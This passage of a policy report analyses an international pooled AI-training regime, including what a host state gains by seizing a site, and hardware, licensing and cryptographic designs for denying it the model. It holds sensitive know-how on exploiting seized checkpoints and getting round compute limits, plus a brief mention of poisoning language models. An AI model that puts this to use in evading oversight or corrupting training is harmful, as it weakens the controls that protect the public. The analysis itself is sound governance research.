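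Sites in a pooled regime would work under easier conditions than those 128 copies. Horoi and colleagues divided a batch of about 524,000 tokens among the copies, so with 128 of them, each copy processed about 4,000 tokens per step, or two passages of text. The gradient from so little text is very noisy. Each site in the ten-country example would process 10 million tokens per step, and even with 250 sites, each would process 400,000. The experiments were also far smaller than the approved job. At 6 FLOP per weight per token, each run with the 178-million-weight model used about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a hundred-millionth of what the approved job would use.

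In Google's tests with 2 billion weights, text scores barely changed between two and 16 learners. Image scores held steady up to eight learners, then fell from 37.6 to 33.6 at 16. Google suggests that larger models and more data would reduce this loss.

Better ways of combining the copies might also help. Horoi and colleagues noticed that the outer step in DiLoCo resembles model merging, in which developers combine several specialised versions of one model. They applied to DiLoCo a merging technique that reduces the influence of the few directions in which the weights have moved most, making the combined update more even. IsoLoCo, their version with momentum, did significantly better than DiLoCo, and its advantage grew with the number of copies. It came much closer to ordinary training, but still fell short. Existing measurements of DiLoCo may therefore overstate what a future project with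 many sites would lose.

### How far the largest runs fall short

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest pretraining runs over the internet had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the computation used for Grok 4. One of them was INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights that Prime Intellect trained on a trillion tokens. Its sites ran DiLoCo with 100 steps between exchanges and sent the differences at 8 bits per weight. They trained for about 38 minutes between exchanges, and each exchange took seven minutes, so chips waited for about 16 per cent of the time. On Epoch AI's index of model capability, INTELLECT-1 scores about the same as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, an ordinary model of the time trained with a similar amount of computation. The comparison is rough, but it shows no sign of a large loss from exchanging updates only occasionally.

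Covenant AI has since trained a larger model, Covenant-72B, over the internet and published its write-up in March 2026. The training method, SparseLoCo, combines DiLoCo with heavy compression. Training a model with 72 billion weights takes about 6 × 10²³ FLOP at 20 tokens per weight, a common rule of thumb. The approved job in the example takes about 800 times as much compute, and GPT-6 Astra used about 1,600 times as much.

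| Run | Approximate FLOP | How many times larger the approved job is |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 5 billion weights and a trillion tokens | 3 × 10²² | 17,000 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² | 8,000 |
| Covenant-72B, at 20 tokens per weight | 6 × 10²³ | 800 |

These runs are small mainly because their organisers had few chips. The largest network that Epoch AI could find in late 2025, Covenant AI's, ran at about 9 × 10¹⁷ useful FLOP per second. A single site at the limit in the example would be seven times faster. Epoch AI expects internet training to stay behind the frontier this decade, more for lack of chips than bandwidth, even though the computation used for such runs has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020. A pooled regime would not face this shortage because it would already have the chips.

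Still, no published result covers the combination the regime would depend on. The ten-country model has about 70 times as many weights as Covenant-72B, and its ten sites would together hold about 162,000 H100-equivalents. These experiments would not have revealed a problem that appears only in very large models or late in a long run. Before committing to a year's most important job, a project could test the method on a run of perhaps 10²⁵ FLOP, which the ten sites could complete in about two days.

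### What loss should a regime plan for?

The loss affects how many sites the approved job needs. If sites exchange updates entirely in the background, ten of them keep almost all of their combined speed, but the job needs more computation to reach the same quality. The next table assumes that the loss grows steadily with each doubling of the number of sites, as in Epoch AI's extrapolation. Its later columns use the earlier two-year example with a fixed site limit.

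| Assumption | Sites at the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange after every batch, a tenth of the speed lost | 10 | 50 | 250 |
| Occasional exchange, no loss | 9 | 45 | 225 |
| Occasional exchange, 13% extra computation with eight sites | 11 | 58 | 316 |
| Occasional exchange, 50% extra computation with eight sites | 16 | 114 | 836 |

For about ten large sites, a loss of 10 to 15 per cent is a defensible estimate and is consistent with Google's scores. Fewer interruptions could offset most of this loss. If Google's assumed failure rate is right, raising useful time from 88 to 98 per cent gives the project 11 per cent more computation from the same chips. A cautious regime would also make sure it could find 16 host countries, in case the more pessimistic figure is correct.

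For hundreds of sites, the evidence supports only a wide range of estimates of the computation needed. At 250 sites, one of the two assumptions implies 38 per cent more computation and the other implies nearly triple the computation. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the number of sites tested. A regime that chose very small sites because it expected low-communication training to join them with little extra computation would be relying on results that don't exist yet.

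A project with many sites could limit the loss by joining neighbouring sites into groups. Fast fibre within each group would let its sites exchange gradients after every batch and train a single copy of the model. Only the exchanges between groups would be occasional, so the loss would depend on the number of groups. With ten groups, the most pessimistic figure in the table falls from 836 sites to 392, still about twice the number of countries in the world.

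## What happens when a host state seizes one site in the middle of a job?

A host that seizes a site partway through a job gets the partly trained model as well as the chips, and the model soon becomes more valuable than the chips. In the ten-site example, a host that waits until the job is 80 per cent done can finish it alone in 180 days, which is exactly the breakout window. The project loses much less, because with suitable software the other nine sites can carry on at about nine tenths of the original speed. This assumes that one state acts alone and the others keep working together.

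### Finishing the job alone

The site limit in the example prevents a host from completing more than 10²⁶ FLOP of training in 180 days, which is enough protection if the host starts from scratch. But under data parallelism, every site normally holds a full copy of the model and the optimiser's records, so a host that seizes one site gets a checkpoint containing the work of all ten. That checkpoint is seconds old if the sites exchange gradients after every batch, and at most about five minutes out of date if they exchange each fragment every 24 steps.

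Suppose the host seizes the site on day 80 of a 100-day job. The project has completed 4 × 10²⁶ of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which leaves 10²⁶. The seized site needs 180 days to do the rest, so the host finishes just as the window closes. It then has a model trained with five times as much compute as the regime was meant to deny it.

The ten sites together do only nine times as much useful work as one site alone, because exchanges between them take a tenth of their speed. A host that seizes one site therefore needs nine days to do each day of work left on the project's schedule. If it seizes the site with five days left, it has the finished model in 45 days, and with one day left, in nine. Stretching those nine days to 180 would have required the regime to limit sites to about 800 H100-equivalents and the project to use 200 of them, so no workable limit protects the last days of a run.

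The host might do better than the nine-to-one ratio. The project uses batches of 100 million tokens to keep ten sites busy, and the model learns less from each token in a large batch. A seized site working alone could adjust the weights after every 10 million tokens, its usual share of a batch. Under the formula from Bergsma and colleagues, this would cut the data needed by roughly a quarter, so a host that seized the site on day 80 might finish in about 130 days. The formula describes whole runs, so this is only a rough estimate for the last fifth of one.

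A shortage of data could slow the host down. The rest of the run needs about 17 trillion tokens. The project could send each site only one day's share at a time, about 83 billion tokens, so the host would find little unused text. The host could substitute public text, probably with some loss of quality.

### The checkpoint may be decisive much earlier

A host can gain what the regime is meant to deny it without finishing the job. In the example, decisive compute is 10²⁶ FLOP, and the project passes that total on day 20. From then on, every host country has a model on its soil trained with at least that much compute.

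| Day of the seizure | Training in the checkpoint (FLOP) | Time the host needs to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Time the host needs to finish the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 180 days | 900 days |
| 10 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 90 days | 810 days |
| 20 | 10²⁶ | None | 720 days |
| 50 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | None | 450 days |
| 80 | 4 × 10²⁶ | None | 180 days |
| 95 | 4.75 × 10²⁶ | None | 45 days |
| 100 | 5 × 10²⁶ | None | None |

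A checkpoint from day 20 would probably be somewhat worse than a model planned to stop there, because developers usually make smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of a run, which improves quality. The host could do this final stage itself. If it took a tenth as much computation as had gone into the checkpoint, the seized site would need 18 days. The model would not be badly undertrained, since by day 20 it would have been trained on about 17 tokens per active weight, close to the common rule of thumb of 20.

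The site limit therefore has to allow for the checkpoint. By the end of a job of J FLOP, the host can seize J FLOP of finished training and add whatever the site completes in the breakout window, so the total stays below decisive compute only if

**site speed < (D − J) ÷ B**

For a job of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, half of decisive compute, the limit falls from about 16,000 H100-equivalents to 8,000, and the project needs two sites instead of one. For a job larger than decisive compute, D − J is negative and no limit on site size works. Frontier jobs are likely to be this large, so no limit would work for them unless the designers divide the weights among the sites so that no host has them all.

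### Running the finished model

Once training is complete, anyone with the weights and enough chips can use the model straight away, so a breakout window measured in training time offers no protection. If the approved job covers only pretraining, the host would still want some reinforcement learning to make the model useful, and a site of this size could do that too.

Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per active weight for each token, a third of what training takes, because the chips don't have to calculate gradients. But chips run less efficiently when they generate text than when they train. At 10 per cent utilisation, within the range that Epoch AI assumes for reinforcement learning, a site with 16,000 H100-equivalents could generate about 800,000 tokens per second with the example's model, enough for 16,000 simultaneous tasks at 50 tokens per second each. If the site ran continuously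 for 180 days, it would produce about 12 trillion tokens.

Whether this is decisive depends on what the regime is meant to prevent. Sixteen thousand tasks at a time might be plenty for finding flaws in other countries' software, but too few to run much of an economy. The site limit still helps by restricting how much the host can use the model. A host that seized a site the size of Colossus 2 could run about 91 times as many tasks.

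Seized weights are also much harder to recover than seized chips. The example's model takes up 10 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, which fits on one large hard drive. Over a 10-gigabit connection, the host could copy it to another building in a little over two hours, or in about 18 hours with the optimiser's records. Even if other states then bombed the site or forced its return, the host would still have the model. To stop the host from using it, they would have to find and disable the other chips that could run it.

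Some of those chips might come from the site itself. Brookings notes that standalone chips such as the H100 and H200 are portable enough to smuggle, whereas Cerebras's much larger WSE-3 is harder to steal. Brookings also lists covert access and the theft of weights among the risks of building AI sites abroad. A host that wanted only the model might therefore copy it quietly without seizing the site.

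### What the other nine sites lose

If the sites exchange gradients after every batch, the job halts as soon as one site stops sending them. *SPARe* (2026), a paper on keeping very large training runs going despite failures, explains that the combined gradient needs a contribution from every group of chips. The remaining sites have to form a new group without the missing one before they can continue.

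Meta has measured how long such a restart takes. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that spans several neighbouring buildings. In ordinary synchronous training, one failed chip sent every chip back to the last checkpoint, and recovery took up to ten minutes. Reconnecting the chips took about 200 seconds of that, compared with 17 seconds for a system with 16,000 chips. Something failed every 18 minutes, so the chips did useful work only 44 per cent of the time.

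A seizure happens once, so a ten-minute stop would hardly matter. It matters more whether the job can continue without the lost site. Meta's engineers changed their software so that each copy of the model can drop out while the others keep training, which raised useful time to 80 per cent. Their layout is similar to a pooled project's, because each copy stays within one building and only gradients pass between buildings. In a 256-chip test by Salpekar and colleagues, losing and readmitting copies made training less steady but did not significantly harm the final model.

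Low-communication training with a quorum avoids even the short stop. The system in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* also leaves missing sites out of its checkpoints, so a later restart wouldn't depend on anything at the seized site.

The central synchroniser, which holds the shared weights, is more of a problem. Its host country could halt the job and would have a nearly current copy of the model, even if it hosted no AI chips. A pooled project would need a standby synchroniser in another country, and that country would have the weights too.

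Losing a tenth of the capacity delays the job in proportion to the work that remains. A seizure on the first day stretches the run from 100 days to 111, while one on day 50 adds about six days and one on day 80 adds two. The checkpoint gains value every day, so a host that wants the model would do best to cooperate almost to the end, when the loss of computing capacity would barely delay the job.

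The project could suffer more if a seized site stayed connected and sent false updates. Even accidental errors are hard to trace. Salpekar and colleagues report 37 interruptions from numerical faults during a run on about 32,000 chips. They traced all 37 to seven servers, but the investigations took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion had jumped in value. A saboteur could make subtler changes.

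A host state could also corrupt the model by poisoning its training data. According to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, research has found that the number of poisoned samples needed to corrupt a language model stays nearly constant however large the training set is. The project should therefore disconnect a site at the first sign of a seizure and go back to a checkpoint from before the trouble began. Google's system would help because it logs which sites contributed to each step and can replay a run exactly.

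### How each host gets a veto

The delay stays small only if nine sites are enough. If the software needs all ten, or the deadline is firm and the project has no capacity to spare, any host can stop the job from finishing on time by switching off its own site. It could do this without sending in soldiers, by citing a power shortage or a safety inspection, and then offer to cooperate again in return for concessions on trade or something else unrelated to AI. If the job can't continue without that site, the threat grows as the job runs, because the partners have more work to lose.

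Smaller sites mean more host states, and so more governments that can stop the job. Suppose each host has a 2 per cent chance of pulling out during the run, independently of the others. The chance that at least one pulls out is 18 per cent with ten hosts, 64 per cent with 50 and 99 per cent with 250. The 2 per cent is illustrative, but a job that needs 50 governments to cooperate throughout is fragile at almost any realistic figure.

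If the training software can tolerate a missing site, a host state that seizes its site can delay the run but can't veto it. In the ten-site example, one host's departure would lengthen the run by at most 11 days. The easiest protection is for the regime to allow 112 days instead of 100, so that nine sites would be enough and the tenth would be a spare.

### What a spare site costs

If the deadline can't move, the project needs extra sites, each in another country. The next table assumes that sites drop out on the first day, which is the worst case. The cost covers the site and its chips at Colossus 2's price per H100-equivalent, but not the additional fibre.

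| Sites in the project | Length of the run with all sites | After losing one | After losing two | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 days | 111 days | 125 days | None |
| 11 | 91 days | 100 days | 111 days | $0.5 billion |
| 12 | 83 days | 91 days | 100 days | $1.1 billion |

One spare site adds a tenth to the cost of the hardware. The spare could work on the job with the others, in which case the 11 sites would finish nine days early, or it could generate synthetic data or run small experiments until it was needed. Meta similarly keeps some chips on standby, because finding replacements for failed ones could otherwise take up to five minutes. Faster links between the sites could partly replace a spare, since they leave more slack in the schedule.

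The larger drawback of a spare site may be political. Including an eleventh site in the job would put a full copy of the model in an eleventh country, whose government could seize it. The project could limit this risk by sending the weights to the spare site only after another site had dropped out. It would then give up the early finish, and the spare's host would still receive the model if the project used the site.

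### Losing sites in a war

A project can lose a site suddenly even if the host state does nothing hostile. In March 2026, Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and one landed near a third in Bahrain, according to *Iran's revenge*, an Associated Press report (Chan, 2026). Amazon's guards, fences and cameras were meant to keep out intruders and could not stop an attack from the air.

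Amazon soon warned customers to expect a prolonged recovery because of the physical damage (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). Six months later, it announced that it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). Amazon's Bahrain region was effectively offline. By then, most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy.

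The strikes suggest that a pooled project should plan for permanent losses as well as short outages, since a 100-day job can't wait six months for a site to come back. The customers' experience also supports keeping recent checkpoints in several countries. A data-parallel job does this automatically, which is an advantage of giving every host a full copy.

A project can also lose several sites at once. Mike Chapple, an IT professor at the University of Notre Dame, told Chan that Amazon can normally absorb the loss of one data centre, but that losing several in the same zone could leave too little capacity for the work. Amazon keeps the zones of each region within 100 kilometres of each other, which protects against a fire or a local power cut better than against a war. A project with two sites in the Gulf could have lost both in the same week, so one spare would not have been enough. Placing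 sites so that no likely conflict could reach more than one of them would be safer, and it is practical because distance slows training only slightly.

The Gulf strikes hit general cloud facilities, and no frontier training run is known to have been disrupted. But AI sites are becoming targets. Help Net Security reports that about a month after the strikes, Iran threatened a $30 billion Stargate data centre in the UAE, though it did not carry out the attack. A site limit may make each site less tempting to strike, because destroying one of ten small sites delays the job by 11 days at most.

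### Does splitting the work defeat the limit?

Kryś and colleagues argue that progress in multi-site training makes it harder for governments to oversee AI by watching large clusters. A regime that relies on small sites might seem to undermine that safeguard when its own project perfects ways to join them.

Suppose a host has three hidden clusters of 5,000 H100-equivalents each. None could do much alone in 180 days. If the host links them to the seized site with low-communication training, its capacity nearly doubles, and the time it needs to reach decisive compute from scratch falls from 180 days to about 94. The actual time would be slightly longer, because training is less efficient when sites exchange updates only occasionally.

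The main reply is that the regime monitors the pooled chips. Its inspectors know where each site is, how many chips it holds, which other sites it connects to and which job it is running. To run a secret second job across several pooled sites, a state would need operators in other countries to cooperate without the inspectors noticing. The approved project also gives a host state no more chips than the limit already allows. Declining to use the methods for training across sites would not keep them from anyone, since Google, Prime Intellect and others have published the essentials.

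This reply is convincing for pooled chips before a seizure. Monitoring can warn of a seizure, but once the host has thrown the inspectors out, it can't stop the host from linking the site to others. Monitoring never covers hidden chips, so the limit itself has to allow for them. If inspectors thought a country might be hiding 5,000 H100-equivalents, they could subtract that number from its limit of 16,000. If they did the same for every host in the example, the project would need 15 sites instead of ten.

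## Can sites be designed so that large jobs run only when several take part?

Designers could make a large job depend on several countries, but they would have to choose between keeping the model from a host that seizes a site and keeping the job running. If each site holds only some of the model's layers, a host that seizes one gets no working model, but any one host can stop the job. If each site holds a full copy, the job survives a seizure, but the host gets the model. Special chips, short-lived licences and encryption could strengthen either arrangement, but nobody yet makes chips known to withstand a government that physically holds them.

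### Fixed groups of chips

Chips can train a large model together only if they exchange data quickly, so one proposal, the "fixed set", would restrict how fast they can communicate. Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, proposed it in 2024, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) includes it in a survey of 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI. Each chip would communicate at full speed only with a preauthorised group, called a pod, and slowly with everything else.

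Scher and Thiergart adapted the idea to existing chips by moving the restriction into the network equipment. Their example puts 128 H100s in each pod and limits traffic between pods to 1 megabit per second. They chose this limit by comparing the traffic needed to run a model with the traffic needed to train it. A pod that runs Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, takes in about 85 kilobytes of text per second. A pod that trains the same model by ordinary data parallelism must send 131 gigabytes of gradients per second, about 1.5 million times as much. Scher and Thiergart assume low-communication methods could cut this to 13 megabytes per second, and they set the limit about a hundred times lower.

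A site with 16,000 H100s would contain 125 such pods. If the restriction held after a seizure, a pod working alone could complete about 8 × 10²³ FLOP in 180 days, less than a hundredth of decisive compute. But the approved job couldn't run either, because even with 4-bit compression, Streaming DiLoCo needs about 80 gigabits per second at each site, and the 125 pods would have only 125 megabits per second in total.

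Making the pod as large as the site creates the opposite problem. Ansari mentions a limit of 1 gigabyte per second outside the pod, an idea from a US government consultation on chip exports. If each of 16,000 chips could send that much, the site could send 128 terabits per second, more than the ten-country job needs to exchange gradients after every batch. A host could also use this allowance to link a seized site to hidden chips.

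Fixed sets would therefore help a pooled regime mainly by requiring several states to act together to unlock a large job. The pods would stay separate by default, and the chips would allow faster links between pods only while holding a valid permit for the approved job. Without a permit, a site could still run finished models and small experiments, so a dispute among the partners wouldn't shut down the host's everyday AI services. A host that seized the site could also run finished models and small experiments. A pod of 128 H100s has about 10 terabytes of memory, enough to run the ten-country model at 8 bits per weight.

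The slow links would also hinder ordinary use. Loading the Llama model at 1 megabit per second would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart would open the fast links briefly, perhaps once every 48 hours. They expect suitable network equipment to take less than two years to develop. Inspectors and cameras would be needed to detect any changes to it, and they acknowledge that a state leaving the agreement could easily undo the restriction. After a seizure, only limits built into the chips would have a chance of working. Ansari considers these speculative and cites other researchers' warning that advances in distributed training are making them less useful.

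### Operating licences signed by several states

An operating licence is a digitally signed message that allows a chip to keep working for a limited time. The US think tank CNAS (2024) notes that some commercial hardware already uses such licences. A pooled regime could share the signing power among several states, so a host that seized a site would soon need a renewal it couldn't issue alone.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a version in which a small security processor controls each AI chip. The processor accepts new software only if every state in an agreed group has signed it. The software expires after a set period, such as three months, and the chip locks unless it has received a replacement. If the states can't agree on new rules, a majority can extend the old ones.

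As long as the lock works, the breakout window for training on the seized chips is the time left on the licence. In the ten-site example, a shorter window would let the regime either allow larger sites or make the end of the run safer.

| Longest remaining life of the licence | Site limit it would allow (H100-equivalents) | Sites needed at that limit | Final period in which a host could finish the job alone, if sites stay at 16,000 |
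|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 16,000 | 10 | 20 days |
| 90 days | 32,000 | 5 | 10 days |
| 30 days | 97,000 | 2 | 3 days |
| 7 days | 418,000 | 1 | 19 hours |

Raising the site limit gives a host more time in which it could seize a site and finish the job alone, because a larger site works faster. If the limit were as high as the licence allows, a host could do this by seizing a site in the last 20 days. With small sites and weekly licences, that period would be less than a day.

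Licences could also expire after a set amount of computation instead of a set number of days. Ansari describes a design by Petrie in which many small circuits on a chip deduct each calculation from an allowance and stop the chip when the allowance runs out. One day's training at a limited site uses about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. If the partners topped up the allowance daily, a host that seized the site could complete less than a hundredth of decisive compute before the chips stopped.

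The choice of signatories matters as much as the licence's length. Aarne and Petrie also discuss licences that need a signature from only one of several major states. These protect chip owners from political pressure, because all those states would have to agree to disable a chip. They would not protect against seizure by a host that is a signatory, since it could license the site itself. Requiring every signature instead would let any signatory stop the job.

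A threshold between these extremes works better. Suppose ten states can sign and any seven signatures are enough. A host that seized the site would need six other states to sign with it, and stopping the job would take four refusals. At the 2 per cent chance of withdrawal used earlier, a licence that needed all ten signatures would fail 18 per cent of the time, and one that needed seven would fail about three times in 100,000. Allies tend to act together, so the real risk with seven would be higher, but still far lower than with a unanimous rule.

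Aarne and Petrie worry that a group able to block renewals could use that power to coerce everyone else. For example, a state that had secretly defeated the locks on its own chips could refuse to sign for the others and become the only one with working hardware. States might also secretly sign extensions of old rules for themselves. Keeping each state's signing key in a device that numbers every signature could make secret signatures harder to produce.

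The scheme depends on how long the lock can resist skilled engineers with physical access to the chip. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspections do, because perfect resistance is unrealistic. That standard is sensible for catching secret violations, but a host that has just seized a site with soldiers doesn't care whether anyone notices. A pooled regime therefore needs chips that can physically resist tampering for at least as long as other states need to respond.

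Some of the technology this would need already exists. The H100 has keys built in at manufacture and can prove to an outsider which firmware it is running. RAND has described a licence whose expiry cuts a chip to 1 per cent of its speed, which would leave a seized site of 16,000 H100s with the computing power of 160. But Ansari finds no prototype that requires several parties to approve a training run, and cites an estimate that secure on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to reach enough chips. If work started now, enough chips would have them some time between 2032 and 2034. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about a secure processor added to existing chips, which they think engineers could design and test in under two years.

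States that distrust each other's components could fit two security processors, one from each rival bloc, and require both to agree. Aarne and Petrie suggest that raising the security overhead from 5 per cent to 10 per cent, for example, would be bearable. A more basic problem is that licences control chips, not model weights, so a host that had copied the model could run it on unlicensed hardware elsewhere.

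### Dividing the layers among sites

A project can split a model across countries with pipeline parallelism, so that a host country that seizes its site does not get the complete model. In the ten-country example, each site would hold a tenth of the layers and pass its results to the next site.

The traffic depends on the model's width, which is how many numbers represent each token as it passes between layers. At the Llama model's width of 16,384, with 16 bits per number, a batch of 100 million tokens produces about 26 terabits at each boundary. Over the 10.4 seconds available for each batch, that is about 2.5 terabits per second each way, a fortieth of the 100 terabits per second that the sites would need to exchange gradients after every batch. A model with 5 trillion weights might be wider, which would increase the traffic in proportion.

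The links would need some spare capacity so that sites didn't wait too long for each other. With 10 terabits per second on each link and each batch cut into 200 pieces, a batch would take about 10.2 seconds. About 9.3 seconds would go to arithmetic, 0.4 to waiting for the chain to fill and empty, and 0.4 to moving data along it. The job would therefore finish on time, using links with a tenth of the capacity.

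Compression could reduce the traffic further, but this data is harder to compress than gradients because errors build up as it passes from layer to layer. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025), from Pluralis Research, describes a way to avoid this problem. The researchers noticed that some of a model's weight matrices come to use only a few independent directions during training. They forced these matrices to share a small set of directions from the start and gave every site a copy of the set. A site then sends only each token's position along those directions, and the next site reconstructs the token's full list of numbers.

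Pluralis achieved its compression of up to a hundredfold this way. Its 8-billion-weight model, split across four regions, learned about as well as one trained over data-centre links. In *ResBM*, Aboudib, Lopez Portillo and colleagues (2026) reached 128-fold compression with small networks, trained along with the rest of the model, that shrink the data before each boundary and expand it afterwards. At that rate, the ten-country job would send only about 20 gigabits per second across each boundary. But no published test comes near the size of that job. *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (2026) reports results for a model with just 150 million weights.

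A host that seized one site would get about 500 billion weights that don't work on their own. It could still train a new model from scratch, but only with the compute the site limit allows. Dividing the layers therefore means the limit again restricts what a host can gain by seizing a site, even when the job is larger than decisive compute. The stolen layers might give the host some head start, so a cautious regime would lower the limit to allow for it.

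A patient host might instead try to steal the other nine parts. Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, propose a defence in which parts taken at different times don't fit together. Every so often, two neighbouring sites agree on a random matrix T. One site multiplies the weights at its exit by T, the next multiplies the weights at its entrance by the inverse, T⁻¹, and both discard T. The two changes cancel:

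**(exit weights × T) × (T⁻¹ × entrance weights) = exit weights × entrance weights**

If the first site passed the second a single number, the first might multiply it by 4 and the second divide it by 4. The model would still give the same answers, but a thief who combined the new first part with an old second part would get values four times too large. Real transformations mix thousands of numbers together, which makes the mismatch much harder to correct.

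Long and colleagues applied 10,000 such changes to models with 0.5 billion and 1 billion weights, and the models' predictions stayed almost the same. In training runs with versions of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, changing the matrices every 100 steps added 1.6 per cent to the training time. The researchers also joined mismatched parts of a 1-billion-weight model and tried to repair it with further training. Reaching a modest level of quality took at least 60 per cent of the computation needed to train a model to that level from scratch.

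If that ratio held for the ten-country model, repairing a stolen set would take 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 540 days at a limited site. It might not hold, because Long and colleagues put a mismatch between every pair of layers, while ten sites would have only nine mismatches in the whole model, which might be easier to repair. They also ran all their tests on single machines and assumed that most participants are honest. Even their result falls short of the goal in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), which defines a "Protocol Model" as one that no group can extract for less than the cost of training it again.

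The defence may also conflict with compression. Long and colleagues used an optimiser called Muon because it works well with their transformations, but Aboudib and colleagues found that models trained with Muon are harder to compress. A project with dedicated fibre could skip compression.

Dividing the layers among the sites also slows the model down after pretraining. To generate text, the model has to pass each new token through all ten sites before it can start on the next one. On a 20,000-kilometre ring, the signal's travel time alone is a tenth of a second, so the model can't generate any single answer faster than ten tokens per second. Each reinforcement learning attempt would take at least five times as long as on a single site, which we assumed earlier generates 50 tokens per second. The sites could make up for some of the lost time by working on many attempts at once.

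The same dependence would protect the finished model. Scher and Thiergart suggest having one internationally monitored data centre do a small but essential part of the work of running a model, so that nobody can use the model without the monitors' knowledge. But Long and colleagues warn that if nobody holds all the weights, nobody can easily inspect them for safety problems or switch the model off. Members of a regime would have to arrange joint tests and agree in advance how to switch the model off.

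### Placing the synchroniser outside the host countries

In Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, a central synchroniser needs a minimum number of sites, called a quorum, for each update to the shared model. A regime could put the synchroniser in a country with no AI site and set the quorum at seven of ten sites. The shared model would then advance only when several countries took part.

This would stop a host from taking over the whole job by seizing a site. The partners could drop the site from the list and stop sending it updates, and its copy of the model would fall behind as the others kept training. The synchroniser would also be cheap. With ten sites and Streaming DiLoCo's schedule, it would handle about 3 terabits per second in each direction and hold perhaps 40 terabytes, which a few dozen large servers could store.

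Requiring a minimum number of sites wouldn't stop the seized site from training alone. Under the design in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, no site waits for the synchroniser, so the host could continue at about a tenth of the project's speed. The minimum applies only to the shared model, which the host no longer needs.

Any country that houses the synchroniser could seize it and the weights it holds. A country with few AI chips could do less with the weights, but it could still pass them on. Google's algorithm already allows several machines to share the synchroniser's work, each handling some pieces of the model. If the model has 24 pieces, six neutral countries could take four each, and none would have the whole model. This would protect the synchroniser but add little to the project's overall security while ten other countries still hold full copies.

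The software exists, so an international project would mainly have to choose a location and agree who controls the list of participating sites.

### Encrypting checkpoints under shared keys

An encrypted checkpoint is useless to a thief without the key. States can divide the key so that no single government has it, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. In the simplest version, the key is the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each state receives one other point on the line. Infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so one state learns nothing about the key. Two states can combine their points to draw the line and find the key. To require seven states instead of two, the designers use a curve that takes seven points to determine.

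Encryption itself would slow the job very little. A checkpoint of the ten-country model takes up 80 terabytes. A site with 16,000 H100s has about 2,000 servers, so each would encrypt 40 gigabytes, which an ordinary processor can do in well under a minute.

Restarts are harder to handle. Large training systems fail often and sometimes need to reload a checkpoint, and seven governments can't meet to approve each restart. They could let computers approve routine restarts automatically, or leave a temporary key at the site. Automatic approval would need reliable rules for recognising a seizure of the site, and the host could take a temporary key.

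Encrypted storage protects backups and stolen disks, but a running site has to decrypt the weights to train with them. A host that seized the site while it was running might copy them from the chips' memory. Scher and Thiergart suggest encrypting the weights so that only particular chips can decrypt them, but doubt that this would survive a physical attack unless manufacturers hardened the chips considerably. Aarne and Petrie go further and suggest chips that block transfers of weights to any unapproved device. Like licences, both ideas need hardware that resists physical attack.

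In theory, the sites could compute on encrypted or divided numbers without ever holding the weights in readable form. Long and colleagues rule out this kind of cryptography because it would take far too much computation or communication at scale.

Shared keys are most useful when a model's layers are divided among sites. Each site could store an encrypted backup of another site's layers, about 8 terabytes including the optimiser's records. If a host seized its site, seven of the other states could combine their shares of the key and send the missing layers to a spare site. The transfer would take about six seconds over a 10-terabit link, so the interruption's length would depend mostly on how quickly the governments agreed. The cryptography is mature, but no group of states is known to control a large model's checkpoints this way.

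### Comparing the designs

| Design | What it denies a seizing host | Cost to the approved job | Status | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed groups of chips | Large training runs on the seized chips | Stops the job unless several states can unlock the links | Network version buildable soon, chip version speculative | The host can't remove the limit in time |
| Licences signed by several states | Use of the seized chips after expiry | Regular renewals, and a veto for any group able to block them | Simple commercial licences exist, multi-state ones don't | The chips resist physical attack, and the host can't gather enough signatures |
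| Layers divided among sites | A complete model | Needs every site, and generates text slowly | Small models trained across regions | The host can't steal or cheaply rebuild the missing layers |
| Synchroniser outside the host countries | Control of the shared job | A few dozen servers and their links | Software exists | Its own host stays neutral |
| Checkpoints encrypted under shared keys | Stored copies of the model | Little, apart from approval of restarts | Cryptography exists | The host can't copy weights from working chips |

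Dividing the model's layers is the only option that does not depend on tamper-resistant chips to keep the complete model from a host. Licences and fixed sets would add the most protection if the host wanted to use the seized chips for training, but they would leave a full copy of the model exposed.

### How many parts should the model have?

A project doesn't have to choose between ten full copies and ten separate parts. Suppose that N sites divide the model into P parts, with the same number of sites holding each part. The sites then form N ÷ P chains, each containing one complete model. If a host seizes one site, its chain breaks and the others continue, so the share of the project's speed that remains is

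**1 − P ÷ N**

The next table applies this to ten sites. It assumes that the project has no spare site and that a seizure happens on day 50 of a 100-day run.

| Parts | Share of the model at each site | Hosts that must combine to get the whole model | Speed after losing one site | Delay if the loss comes on day 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full copies) | All | 1 | 90% | 6 days |
| 2 | A half | 2 | 80% | 13 days |
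| 5 | A fifth | 5 | 50% | 50 days |
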